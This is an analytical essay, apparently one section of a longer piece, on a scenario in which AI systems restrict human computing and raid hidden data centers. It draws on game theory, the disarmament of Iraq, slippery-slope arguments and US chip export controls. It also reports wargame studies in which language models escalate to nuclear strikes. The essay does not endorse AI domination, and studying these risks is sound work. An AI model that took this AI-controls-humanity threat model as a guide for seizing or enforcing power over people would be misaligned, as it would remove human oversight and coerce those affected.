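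The AIs would also have milder options than a raid. If they could easily inspect the site, they might confirm that it was doing medical research and let it continue under supervision. Jervis thinks inspections can ease the security dilemma considerably by removing immediate worries and giving warning of later ones. But even perfect inspectors can't rule out that a peaceful group will later become hostile. If the hospital's chips would be dangerous under its next director, the AIs might confiscate them anyway.

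People would have to make a similar calculation about the AIs. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) use a simple game in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* to show how two peaceful sides can end up in conflict. Each side either holds back or acts aggressively. If both hold back, each gets 1, and if both are aggressive, each gets 0. If only one is aggressive, it gets *g*, which is less than 1, and the other loses *l*. So a peaceful side prefers to hold back if it can count on the other to do the same.

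Suppose a peaceful side thinks there is a chance *m* that the other side is hostile and will certainly be aggressive. If it holds back, it can expect (1 − *m*) − *ml* at best. If it is aggressive, it can expect up to (1 − *m*)*g*. Holding back is better only when *m* is no greater than (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*). With *g* at 0.5 and *l* at 2, this limit is 20 percent. Two peaceful sides that each thought the other had a 25 percent chance of being hostile would both be aggressive and get 0, when each could have had 1 if both had held back.

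If *l* rises to 4.5, the limit falls to 10 percent. The two sides are equals in the game, but people would have far more to lose from a surprise attack than the AIs would, so they might take precautions at a level of suspicion too low for the AIs to act on. One such precaution is a hidden data center, and the AIs would then have to decide what it meant.

### How a few violators could spoil trust in everyone

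So far, each group has been responsible only for its own conduct. In practice, the AIs might rely on a town council or a national government to keep its people within the limits. If someone violated them, the AIs would have to decide what to infer about that council or government.

The political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter studied a similar problem in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), which examines how small groups of extremists wreck peace talks that most people support. Their main case is the Israeli-Palestinian peace process of the 1990s. After a bombing by the militant group Hamas, Israelis had to judge whether the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat was unable or unwilling to stop such attacks. An attack could destroy trust in Arafat even if he had nothing to do with it.

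Kydd and Walter's argument implies that strong moderates may lose more trust than weak ones. Suppose the AIs think there is an 80 percent chance that a council is honestly trying to enforce the limits. If the council is dishonest, someone will build a secret data center 80 percent of the time. If it is honest and has an effective police force, this will happen only 10 percent of the time. When the AIs find a secret site, their trust in the council should fall from 80 to 33 percent. But if they know that the police are ineffective, and that secret sites would appear 70 percent of the time even under an honest council, their trust should fall only to 78 percent, because the council may have been unable to stop the construction.

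This gives anyone who wants a conflict an easy way to start one. A few people could build a data center, hide it poorly so that the AIs find it, and then recruit from the people the AIs punish.

AIs with very good surveillance might avoid suspecting a whole town, because they could identify who built a secret site and leave the neighbors alone. AIs with hardly any surveillance would seldom find a violation. Collective suspicion seems most likely between these extremes, when the AIs can find a secret site but can't tell who knew about it.

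### Would superhuman observers make fewer mistakes?

Mistakes about who would win could also cause a conflict, and Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree about this. If each side is optimistic enough about its own chances, no peaceful split will satisfy both. In the earlier example, war would destroy a fifth of the world's compute, so AIs with a 95 percent chance of winning expect 0.76 of the original total. If people put their own chance at 5 percent, they expect 0.04, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. But if they put it at 40 percent, they expect 0.32, and the two sides together want 1.08 times what exists. With these numbers, any human estimate above 30 percent rules out a deal.

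Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such disagreements. Test scores reveal little about how an AI would do in a war, and nobody has fought this kind of war. The fighting might be largely digital, and biological weapons that kill people would not affect software. AIs may behave unpredictably in new situations and make decisions far faster than people can follow. The two sides may analyze the same evidence differently, and each would have an incentive to bluff. People who think of AI as a docile tool may not consider that they could lose.

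Most of these reasons concern how hard it is for people to understand AIs. They are weaker reasons to think that AIs would misjudge people, who have left an enormous written record of their fears, plans and wars. An AI far more capable than the human-level ones Goldstein has in mind might estimate the strength of a hidden project very accurately, and could easily do the arithmetic in the table above. It would presumably know that a ban leads harmless people to work in secret.

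This is a good reply to the claim that AIs would be systematically paranoid, but it doesn't show that they would leave harmless people alone, because they might still act on a 14 percent chance. Through better surveillance, the AIs would learn more about what people were doing than about what those people would want in ten years, which some of them might not know themselves. Even if the AIs understood people well, people could go on misjudging the AIs and behave more aggressively as a result.

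Theorists also disagree about how much better information helps. In Kydd's model, conflicts between two peaceful states should make up a small share of all conflicts, and that share should shrink as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when the two sides meet repeatedly. Even if misreadings are very rare, a substantial chance of needless conflict can remain. An observer that misreads one harmless act in a thousand has a 63 percent chance of making at least one mistake over a thousand acts, and a single mistake can start a long spiral of conflict.

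People may not realize that the AIs have made a mistake. Suppose the AIs misread a hospital's new scanner as a cluster of chips and cut off its power. The hospital knows it did nothing wrong, so it sees an unprovoked attack and secretly buys a generator, which the AIs then discover. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a misunderstanding: one side doesn't know what the other thinks it saw. Superhuman AIs could reduce the danger by explaining their actions and listening to the reply, but only if the hospital believed them.

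### What language models do in simulated crises

No experiment has tested how AIs would react to a secret human data center. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

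At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No player chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing badly. The closest any player came was returning its forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of all choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed off only a quarter of the time.

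Payne also measured how well the models predicted each other, on a scale where all-out nuclear war counts as 1,000 points. Gemini expected its opponents to be more aggressive than they were, by 55 points on average, which may help explain its own aggression. GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to be less aggressive than they were, by 43 points. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, because they learned that they could safely pressure it. Claude's errors almost canceled out. The tournament therefore showed both the excessive suspicion described by the spiral model and the excessive trust that the deterrence model warns about.

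In 18 of the study's 21 games, the software caused at least one accident by replacing a player's nuclear move with a more extreme one and telling only that player. No player told its opponent that the escalation was unintended, and opponents treated it as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human bias of explaining other people's behavior by their character rather than their circumstances. That may be too harsh on the models. Accidents affected only 5 to 15 percent of nuclear moves, so a player who assumed that a move was intentional would usually have been right. As in Kydd's model, a reasonable inference could still make a crisis worse.

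In one game, Claude recognized that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and chose to de-escalate. In another, against a copy of itself, it also recognized that it was in a spiral, but launched several nuclear strikes because it feared that backing down would encourage other rivals. This is some evidence that AIs won't reliably avoid spirals just because they understand them.

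The game's rules encouraged escalation, however. A player generally gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than its opponent, and in several scenarios players were told that restraint would lead to disaster. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a different wargame in which two nuclear powers had a border dispute and the AI players set their own goals. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests the goal mattered more than the model's temperament, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves, while Payne had players choose from a menu, so they can't say which difference between the two games explains the different results.

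A much larger study found less extreme behavior. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. When asked how far a country should escalate a crisis, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. The 95 percent in Payne's study is not directly comparable because it counts whole games, each with many chances to escalate.

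The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

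Researchers had seen similar behavior two years earlier. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run several invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and some started arms races. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they made different decisions when the scenario changed slightly.

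These experiments show that a language model can misjudge an opponent and that its behavior can change sharply with its instructions, but they can't show how often this would happen with future AIs. The models in Payne's study already have newer versions, and they were playing roles the researchers had written, with nothing of their own at stake. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that such wargames are useful for exposing faults in a model but should not guide real policy without a much stronger case for their safety. One reason is that when a language model also referees the game, its output determines both what the players attempt and what happens as a result.

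Researchers could fairly easily run a more direct test. They could tell a model that it had found a secret data center, vary how many harmless groups were hiding one, and ask how likely the builders were to be hostile. A model that reasoned well would lower its estimate from 50 to 14 percent as the share of harmless groups hiding a data center rose from 10 to 60 percent. A harder version would mention only that a strict ban had come into force, so the model would have to infer that harmless groups would start hiding data centers too.

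## How was resistance misread during the disarmament of Iraq?

From 1991 to 2003, the United States and the United Nations tried to keep Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American leaders concluded that it still had weapons to hide. In fact, Saddam Hussein's government had destroyed nearly all of them in 1991. The United States invaded in March 2003, giving the weapons as its main reason.

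Historians know the Iraqi side unusually well because Saddam recorded his meetings and American forces captured the recordings. Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025), a study of why the pressure on Iraq failed, draws heavily on these recordings. The other main source is the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), usually called the Duelfer report after Charles Duelfer, who led the search for weapons after the invasion. Its investigators interviewed captured officials, many of whom feared prosecution, so their testimony is weaker evidence than the recordings.

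### Disarming in secret

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The ceasefire terms banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. A new UN body called UNSCOM would check most of this, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check the nuclear part. The UN would keep the trade embargo it had imposed after the invasion until Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had been importing 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals, so it badly wanted the embargo lifted.

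At first, Saddam tried to keep what he could, declaring some of Iraq's missiles and chemical weapons but concealing its nuclear and biological programs. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of the Duelfer report on Saddam's aims, he expected the sanctions to last three years at most. But the inspectors were more thorough than he had expected, and in July 1991 he ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons industry, to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. If there was nothing left to find, Iraq's false declarations would in a sense become true.

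Iraq destroyed the weapons in secret and kept no proper record, so it could not later prove they were gone. Inspectors then had to establish exactly what Iraq had once possessed, a task that War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* calls impossible. One of Saddam's advisers thought the secret destruction harmed Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait did.

The cover-up continued after the weapons were gone. In September 1991, Iraqi officials tried to stop inspectors from leaving a site with documents about the nuclear program. Engineers tore down a laboratory that had worked on uranium enrichment, removed the topsoil, and built a replica with no detectable trace of enriched uranium. Iraq usually admitted only what inspectors had produced evidence of, a pattern American officials called "cheat and retreat."

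Mahdi Obeidi, the scientist in charge of the laboratory's cover-up, first assumed that Saddam meant to restart the nuclear program. By 1993, Obeidi thought the deception had become more of a reaction to foreign pressure. Inspectors could hardly have seen the difference, because a government will lie about the same buildings whether it is hiding weapons or hiding that it used to have them.

### Why honesty made things worse

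In May 1995, Kamel advised Saddam not to reveal that Iraq had loaded biological agents into weapons. Three months later, Kamel fled to Jordan and told UN inspectors and American intelligence about the weapons.

Iraq then rushed to disclose everything Kamel might know. Security officers drove truckloads of documents to Kamel's chicken farm, and the government invited inspectors to find them, as if Kamel alone had been hiding them. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, which suggested that someone had thrown dirt on them to make them look old.

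A CIA review quoted by Pauly later concluded that the disclosure was a real attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment ended in 1995. At the time, the disclosure made inspectors more suspicious, because it showed that the biological program was larger than the UN had suspected and that Iraq had kept much of it secret through four years of inspections. UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq hid things as well as what it was hiding, and asked to visit more military sites and Saddam's palaces.

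According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020), the UN would not lift sanctions on Iraq if it kept denying its past weapons programs. But to prove that it had disarmed, Iraq had to disclose what it once had, which meant admitting that its earlier declarations were lies. Each admission also made the end of sanctions less likely.

It can be rational to trust a government less after it confesses. Suppose inspectors think there is a 60 percent chance that a government wants to keep banned weapons and a 20 percent chance that it could hide them. If the two are independent, the chance that it has a hidden arsenal is 12 percent. The government then confesses to a program that it concealed for four years. The inspectors give it some credit for honesty and lower the first figure to 40 percent. But they now know that it can hide weapons, so they raise the second figure to nearly 100 percent,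 and the chance of a hidden arsenal rises to about 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but American analysts seem to have reasoned similarly after 1995.

Iraq also struggled to be honest when it tried. Braut-Hegghammer emphasizes that Saddam could not fully control the officials who were supposed to carry out his policy. They feared that a disclosure would anger him even if he had authorized it. He also sent mixed signals. In July 1998, inspectors found an air force document about chemical munitions used in the Iran-Iraq war. They wanted it to account for the munitions, but an Iraqi court jailed the officer who had failed to hide it, and Saddam then set up a committee to purge similar records.

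Pauly accepts much of this but thinks it blames Iraq too much. A confession is worth the risk only if it might be rewarded, and Saddam saw little sign of that. In August 1991 he was already complaining that he had given up his weapons without getting even a piece of bread in return. In 1997, the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that the UN should lift the sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The next year, Congress made it American policy to seek Saddam's overthrow. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that lifting the sanctions had been politically untenable for American leaders. The stronger side therefore had a commitment problem, because even an American president who wanted to reward Iraq for disarming might not have been able to. Saddam told his ministers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or without them.

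### Hiding weapons and hiding Saddam

In the early 1990s, Iraq was hiding missiles, chemical and biological warheads, enrichment equipment and technical documents. Later, most of what it hid concerned the government's safety. Before an inspection, security officers removed papers about Saddam's family, prisoners and human rights abuses. The minister in charge of the arms industry told his managers to conceal illegal purchases of conventional weapons. In late 1998, Saddam barred inspectors from a party headquarters. A former official quoted in the Duelfer report said that the building had nothing to do with weapons and that Saddam thought the inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers.

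Inspectors had good reason to be suspicious, because the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam, had also hidden weapons and documents for him in the early 1990s. Anyone investigating that concealment had to investigate his bodyguards, and Saddam could not easily tell such an investigation from a plot to kill him. The Duelfer report concludes that his security measures made it difficult for Western intelligence to distinguish harmless precautions from efforts to hide weapons.

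The report also suggests that Iraq was secretive because Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Several former officials described such a bluff. Pauly found no new evidence for it in the captured records and thinks the Iraqis mainly feared the consequences of admitting what they had done. I find Pauly's explanation more convincing for the period after 1995, since Iraq handed over a great deal that it could have withheld. But Saddam could have wanted both to satisfy the UN and to keep Iran guessing, and according to the Duelfer report, he never resolved the contradiction.

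Outsiders were badly wrong about what weapons Iraq had in 2003, but they had some grounds for suspicion and may have been right about Saddam's intentions. Several of his closest officials believed that he would have restarted the weapons programs once sanctions ended, although the investigators found no written plan. Iraq also built missiles that flew up to 183 kilometers in tests, beyond the permitted 150.

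### From inspections to air strikes

By August 1998, Iraq's leaders had suspended cooperation with inspectors, having decided that it would never end the sanctions. They backed down in November when the United States threatened to attack. On December 15, the IAEA reported that it had received enough cooperation to do its work, while UNSCOM reported new obstruction. The next day, the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign. According to the Arms Control Association, the two governments had ordered the attack on December 13, expecting a negative report.

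Fairly good evidence suggests that information from the inspections helped American planners choose targets. The World Socialist Web Site (1998), a partisan outlet, collected accounts from mainstream newspapers, including a Washington Post story that said the planners had "benefited immensely" from seven years of inspectors' intelligence. In January, the World Socialist Web Site (1999) summarized reports in the Post and the Boston Globe about electronic spying through UNSCOM. The military analyst Eliot Cohen wrote in *Air Power against Iraq* (1998) that seven years of intelligence on Iraq had allowed more precise targeting than in 1991. But the United States also had its own satellites and spies in those years, so these accounts don't show how many of the nearly 100 targets (U.S. Air Force, *Operation Desert Fox*) came from inspectors.

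To Iraq, the bombing confirmed that the inspectors were spies, as its intelligence service had long assumed. The service had bugged their hotel rooms. A list of suspect buildings that could help inspectors confirm Iraq's disarmament could also help bombers choose targets. After the bombing, Iraq's vice president called UNSCOM a "commission of spies," and no inspectors returned for nearly four years.

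Saddam probably had stronger reasons for the long refusal than the use of inspection data. He already believed that inspections would not end the sanctions, and he needed relief less than before. The UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and other supplies, and revenue from these sales rose from $4.2 billion in 1997 to nearly $18 billion in 2000. Iraq also earned money from smuggling. According to the Duelfer report, Iraq was close to a de facto end to the sanctions by the end of 1999. The controls on Iraq grew more intrusive after 1995 but weakened after 1998, and then gave way to an invasion.

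### Looking for weapons that were gone

In November 2002, with American forces gathering nearby, Saddam let inspectors back in. This time, Iraq mostly cooperated. By the following March, a new UN inspection body had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and Iraq had begun destroying the missiles that exceeded the range limit.

Iraq's cooperation could look like guilt. In February 2003, US secretary of state Colin Powell told the UN about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander ordered another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. Powell presented this as proof of obstruction. A Pentagon study described in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* later found that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread the exchange. Iraqi commanders were under orders to make sure their units had no trace of the old weapons.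 An army hiding weapons would also have removed the words, so the order was poor evidence either way.

Some Iraqis were also unsure whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Saddam told his ministers that inspectors could find nothing because Iraq had nothing. But President George W. Bush seemed so sure that the minister in charge of the arms industry began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something. In December 2002, Saddam told his generals that they would have to fight without such weapons, and morale fell sharply.

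In hindsight, Bush too could not understand why a leader without the weapons would risk a war he was almost certain to lose. The obvious answer is that Saddam didn't think he could avoid the war by cooperating, and by 2003 he was probably right. A year earlier, Bush had told senators that the United States was going to remove Saddam. In March 2003, Bush said privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left the country.

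### Did the pressure work?

One can also read Iraq's disarmament as a success for coercion. Iraq was within a few years of a nuclear weapon in January 1991 but never got one. Saddam destroyed his stockpiles because he feared more force and wanted the sanctions lifted. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) credits UNSCOM with dismantling most of Iraq's weapons capabilities, and Pauly also calls Iraq a nonproliferation success.

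I think this is correct, and it seriously weakens the use of Iraq as evidence that pressure always produces more resistance. The pressure produced secrecy and anger, but it also produced disarmament. Force without inspections had worked less well. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Saddam put more resources into the nuclear program and hid it. The failure in the 1990s came after Iraq disarmed, because the United States couldn't tell that the pressure had worked and had no reward to offer if it had.

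The misreading may not have caused the invasion either. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, the other that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. On the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro take a view similar to the first, arguing that the main aim was to stop a suspected nuclear program before it shifted the balance of power. If the second school is right, even perfect proof of disarmament might not have prevented the invasion.

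The timing suggests that misreading was at most part of the cause of the 2003 invasion. The United States already suspected Iraq of hiding weapons in 1998, and responded with four days of bombing. It invaded only after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, which made American leaders much less willing to accept such a risk. So the spiral model, in which each side's precautions look hostile to the other, explains the mistrust of the 1990s better than it explains the decision to invade.

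### What would be different under AI-imposed limits?

People living under a compute denial could face much the same cheater's dilemma. A town that admitted to having run a secret data center for five years would also be showing the restricting AIs that such things can go unnoticed. If the town had already destroyed the chips, it would need proof, such as the serial numbers and the wreckage. It might also have innocent reasons to keep inspectors out of some buildings, such as protecting private papers or guarding against enemies. And the AIs might have even less to offer than the United States did, because Iraq could hope for an end to the sanctions, while the denial in the scenario is meant to be permanent.

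The comparison with Iraq is weak in other ways. Saddam had invaded two neighbors and used chemical weapons, so outsiders had more reason to expect the worst of him than AIs would have to expect it of a typical town. Iraq could also spy on its inspectors and sometimes clear a site before they arrived, which would be much harder to do against AIs that ran the phone network.

The biggest difference between Iraq and humanity is that Iraq had one government. Saddam could accept a ceasefire, order the weapons destroyed, and have scientists threatened with death if they kept documents at home. But some scientists still carried on forbidden research in secret, and the arms industry hid its purchases from Iraq's own monitoring office. Nobody would have even this much control over humanity, so nobody could declare every hidden chip or promise that no more would be hidden.

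In Iraq, the government that confessed was also the one that came under more suspicion. But under AI-imposed limits, if one town confessed to a hidden data center, the AIs might search all its neighbors more closely, including those with nothing to hide. The neighbors would then have a reason to want the town to keep quiet.

Having many groups could also help, because the AIs could pardon the first town that came forward and let the others see that they had kept their word. Iraq's leaders could judge the value of confessing only from their own treatment, and by the end of 1995 they had concluded that confessing would not get the sanctions lifted.

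## Why does evasion sometimes bring stricter enforcement and sometimes repeal?

When many people evade a rule, its makers can enforce it more strictly, tolerate the evasion, or repeal the rule. Evasion was common throughout American Prohibition, the ban on making and selling alcohol that began in 1920. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum prison sentence for a first offense from six months to five years. The country repealed the ban four years later. By then, the Great Depression had made the jobs and tax revenue from legal brewing much more attractive.

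The argument that denial leads to coercion holds only if AI systems would respond to evasion as Congress did in 1929. Their response may depend on how they make decisions together and on who loses from the limits.

### How a mild ban can lead to a harsh one

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes several ways one decision can make a more extreme one more likely. In one of these, the enforcement need slippery slope, some voters oppose a ban but, once it exists, would rather see it strictly enforced than openly flouted. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, a blog version of this part of the article, gives the example of William Howard Taft, who opposed Prohibition before it passed but later, as chief justice, upheld warrantless wiretaps that helped enforce it.

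Volokh illustrates the idea with an imaginary vote on marijuana. The drug starts out legal, and voters can keep it legal, ban it with mild enforcement, or ban it with harsh enforcement. Any change needs 55 percent of the vote. The last column of the table recasts Volokh's six groups as factions of AI systems deciding whether to limit human computing. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows what such AIs would want or whether they would vote.

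| Group | Share of votes | Ranking, best to worst | Possible view of an AI faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | none, mild, harsh | Leave people alone as far as possible |
| 2 | 20 percent | none, harsh, mild | Limits are unnecessary, but if people can break our rules, other AIs will too |
| 3 | 20 percent | mild, none, harsh | Limit the largest data centers, but don't search homes |
| 4 | 10 percent | mild, harsh, none | Some limit is essential, preferably a gentle one |
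| 5 | 10 percent | harsh, none, mild | Limits are worth having only if they work |
| 6 | 30 percent | harsh, mild, none | Human-built rivals are the greatest danger |

A proposal to go straight from no ban to a harsh one fails with 50 percent of the vote, from groups 4, 5 and 6. A mild ban passes with 60 percent, from groups 3, 4 and 6. Once it is in force, a harsh ban also passes with 60 percent, because group 2 now joins groups 5 and 6. Repealing the harsh ban would then fail with 50 percent, from groups 1, 2 and 3. The voters have ended up with a policy they would have rejected at the start, even though nobody has changed their mind.

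This works because groups 2 and 5 like the mild ban least. If no one ranked the mild ban last, anyone who would vote to go from the mild ban to the harsh one would also have voted to go straight from no ban to the harsh one, so taking two steps would make no difference. But very few such voters may be enough. In another of Volokh's examples, group 2 has only 2 percent of the votes and the slippery slope still occurs.

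Voters who saw this coming could prevent it. If every faction knew that a mild ban would lead to a harsh one, a vote for the mild ban would in effect be a vote for the harsh one, which has only 50 percent support. AIs that could predict each other well might therefore be less likely than human voters to end up with a harsh ban this way. But they would also have to predict how much people would evade the mild ban, and they might get that wrong.

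Evasion can also lead to repeal. Suppose the AIs have adopted a mild limit, and widespread evasion convinces group 3 that the limit isn't worth having. Group 3 now ranks no limit first, a mild one second and a harsh one last. Repeal would pass with 60 percent, from groups 1, 2, 3 and 5, but harsh enforcement would still pass with 60 percent, from groups 2, 5 and 6. Whichever proposal came to a vote first would win, and the factions could not then gather enough votes to reverse it. The same evasion and preferences could therefore lead to either result, depending on who set the agenda.

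Volokh thinks people often lean toward enforcement at this point, because voters resent lawbreakers who get away with it and leaders don't want to look like quitters. AIs might not share these feelings, but another of Volokh's reasons doesn't depend on psychology. A ban drives out the most law-abiding users, which leaves a more alarming group. In the earlier example, hostile groups made up a tenth of those able to build a data center, but as many as half of those that built one in secret.

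### Do governments give emergency powers back?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government grew through crises. It took on new powers during the two world wars and the Depression and gave up many of them afterward, but it never shrank back to where it would have been without the crisis. For example, employers began withholding income tax from most workers' wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and they still do. Higgs called this pattern a ratchet. Officials and businesses that benefit from a new power defend it, courts approve it, and the public gets used to it.

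By this account, if AIs searched every building in a city after finding a secret data center, they might later stop the searches but keep their new right to enter buildings.

Critics can point to much that governments gave back after crises. The United States ended most wartime price controls and rationing soon after the Second World War. Federal spending fell from over 40 percent of the economy at its wartime peak to about 12 percent in 1948, not far above the 1940 level. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest governments, so crises can't fully explain government growth. Statistical tests of whether spending settles at a higher level after a crisis have given mixed results.

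Higgs answers that budgets are a poor measure, because a government can gain a lot of authority without spending much. That is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to test. Higgs also describes how government grew little during the depression of the 1890s, when President Grover Cleveland and others resisted demands to intervene and most of the public still expected government to stay small. A crisis therefore creates an opportunity for more control, but control grows only if someone wants to use that opportunity.

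### Chip controls since 2022

The nearest real case of compute denial is the US attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips there. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, similar chips with slower connections between them, which put them just below the limits and made them legal to sell. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

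The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that former officials had said the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. But the government did not change the limits until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, though nobody outside the company knows how much came from the redesigned chips.

The October 2023 rules covered the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. In April 2025, the US government required a license to export the H20 too. It reversed that decision in July, and in August it approved sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

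The government loosened other controls as well. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration abandoned it that May after protests from industry and allied governments. In July, it dropped license requirements for chip-design software once China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets, which American companies needed. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) lists case-by-case licenses, testing in the United States, and a 25 percent tariff as the conditions.

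Evasion doesn't seem to have been the main reason for any of these concessions. China obtained one by withholding something Americans needed, and others brought revenue to the US government or sales to American companies.

The government tightened the rules again on May 31, 2026, when it said that sellers needed a license for any buyer whose ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let such buyers get Nvidia's newest chips without licenses, although Trump administration officials disputed that the gap existed.

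The rules also generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains a November 19 rule that restricts this. Sellers now need a license if they know that a data center will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips might be diverted from there, with an exception for American-owned buyers. A Brazilian university that has never dealt with China may therefore face new paperwork because of smuggling elsewhere.

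The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term expansion of the controls, though "in fits and starts." This is a fair description, but the expansion is not a strict ratchet, because the controls were loosened several times in 2025.

### How many chips got through

The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. 140,000 chips would be about a tenth of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI, although the share could be anywhere from 1 to 40 percent.

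Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each might sell. Much of the uncertainty comes from undetected smuggling. Epoch AI guesses that investigators and reporters have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, but the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

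An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached a broadly similar figure of 452,000. This agreement adds less support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Epoch AI estimates that chip smuggling about tripled from 2024 to 2025, partly because the controls had made it more profitable. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of chips between April and July 2025, around the time Nvidia couldn't freely sell the H20. More evasion can therefore be a result of stricter rules as well as a reason for them.

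### Prosecutions and chip tracking

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors by filling a site with dummy servers that carried the right labels and serial numbers, and by having one defendant pose as an assistant from a local law firm.

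*5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a way to track chips, lists two California cases. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a server business over an alleged scheme worth more than $300 million. Investigators built the cases from shipping and payment records months or years later.

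The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, less than a fifth of the value of the goods in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend methods that chip companies and private auditors can carry out. One is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip with a round-trip response time of 10 milliseconds or less can be no more than 1,000 kilometers away.

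The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. The version a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism, such as location signals or on-site audits. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

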